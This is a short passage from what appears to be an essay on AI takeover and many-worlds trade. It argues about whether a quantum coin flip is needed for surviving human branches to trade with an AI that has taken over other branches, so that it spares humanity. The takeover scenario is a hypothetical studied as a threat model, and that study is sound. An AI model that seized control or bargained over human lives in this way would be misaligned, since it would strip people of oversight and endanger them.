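But if survivors can trade for the lives of people in other branches, the coin is also less necessary, because the trade needs so few surviving branches. Suppose that an AI must give up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare humanity, and that the survivors will give up a thousandth of theirs in return. The surviving branches then need only about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the branches that fail. If quantum noise would lead officials to choose the other policy in even that small a share of branches, the coin isn't needed. If both policies would fail, the coin is useless, because neither half of the branches would have any survivors to trade on behalf of the other.
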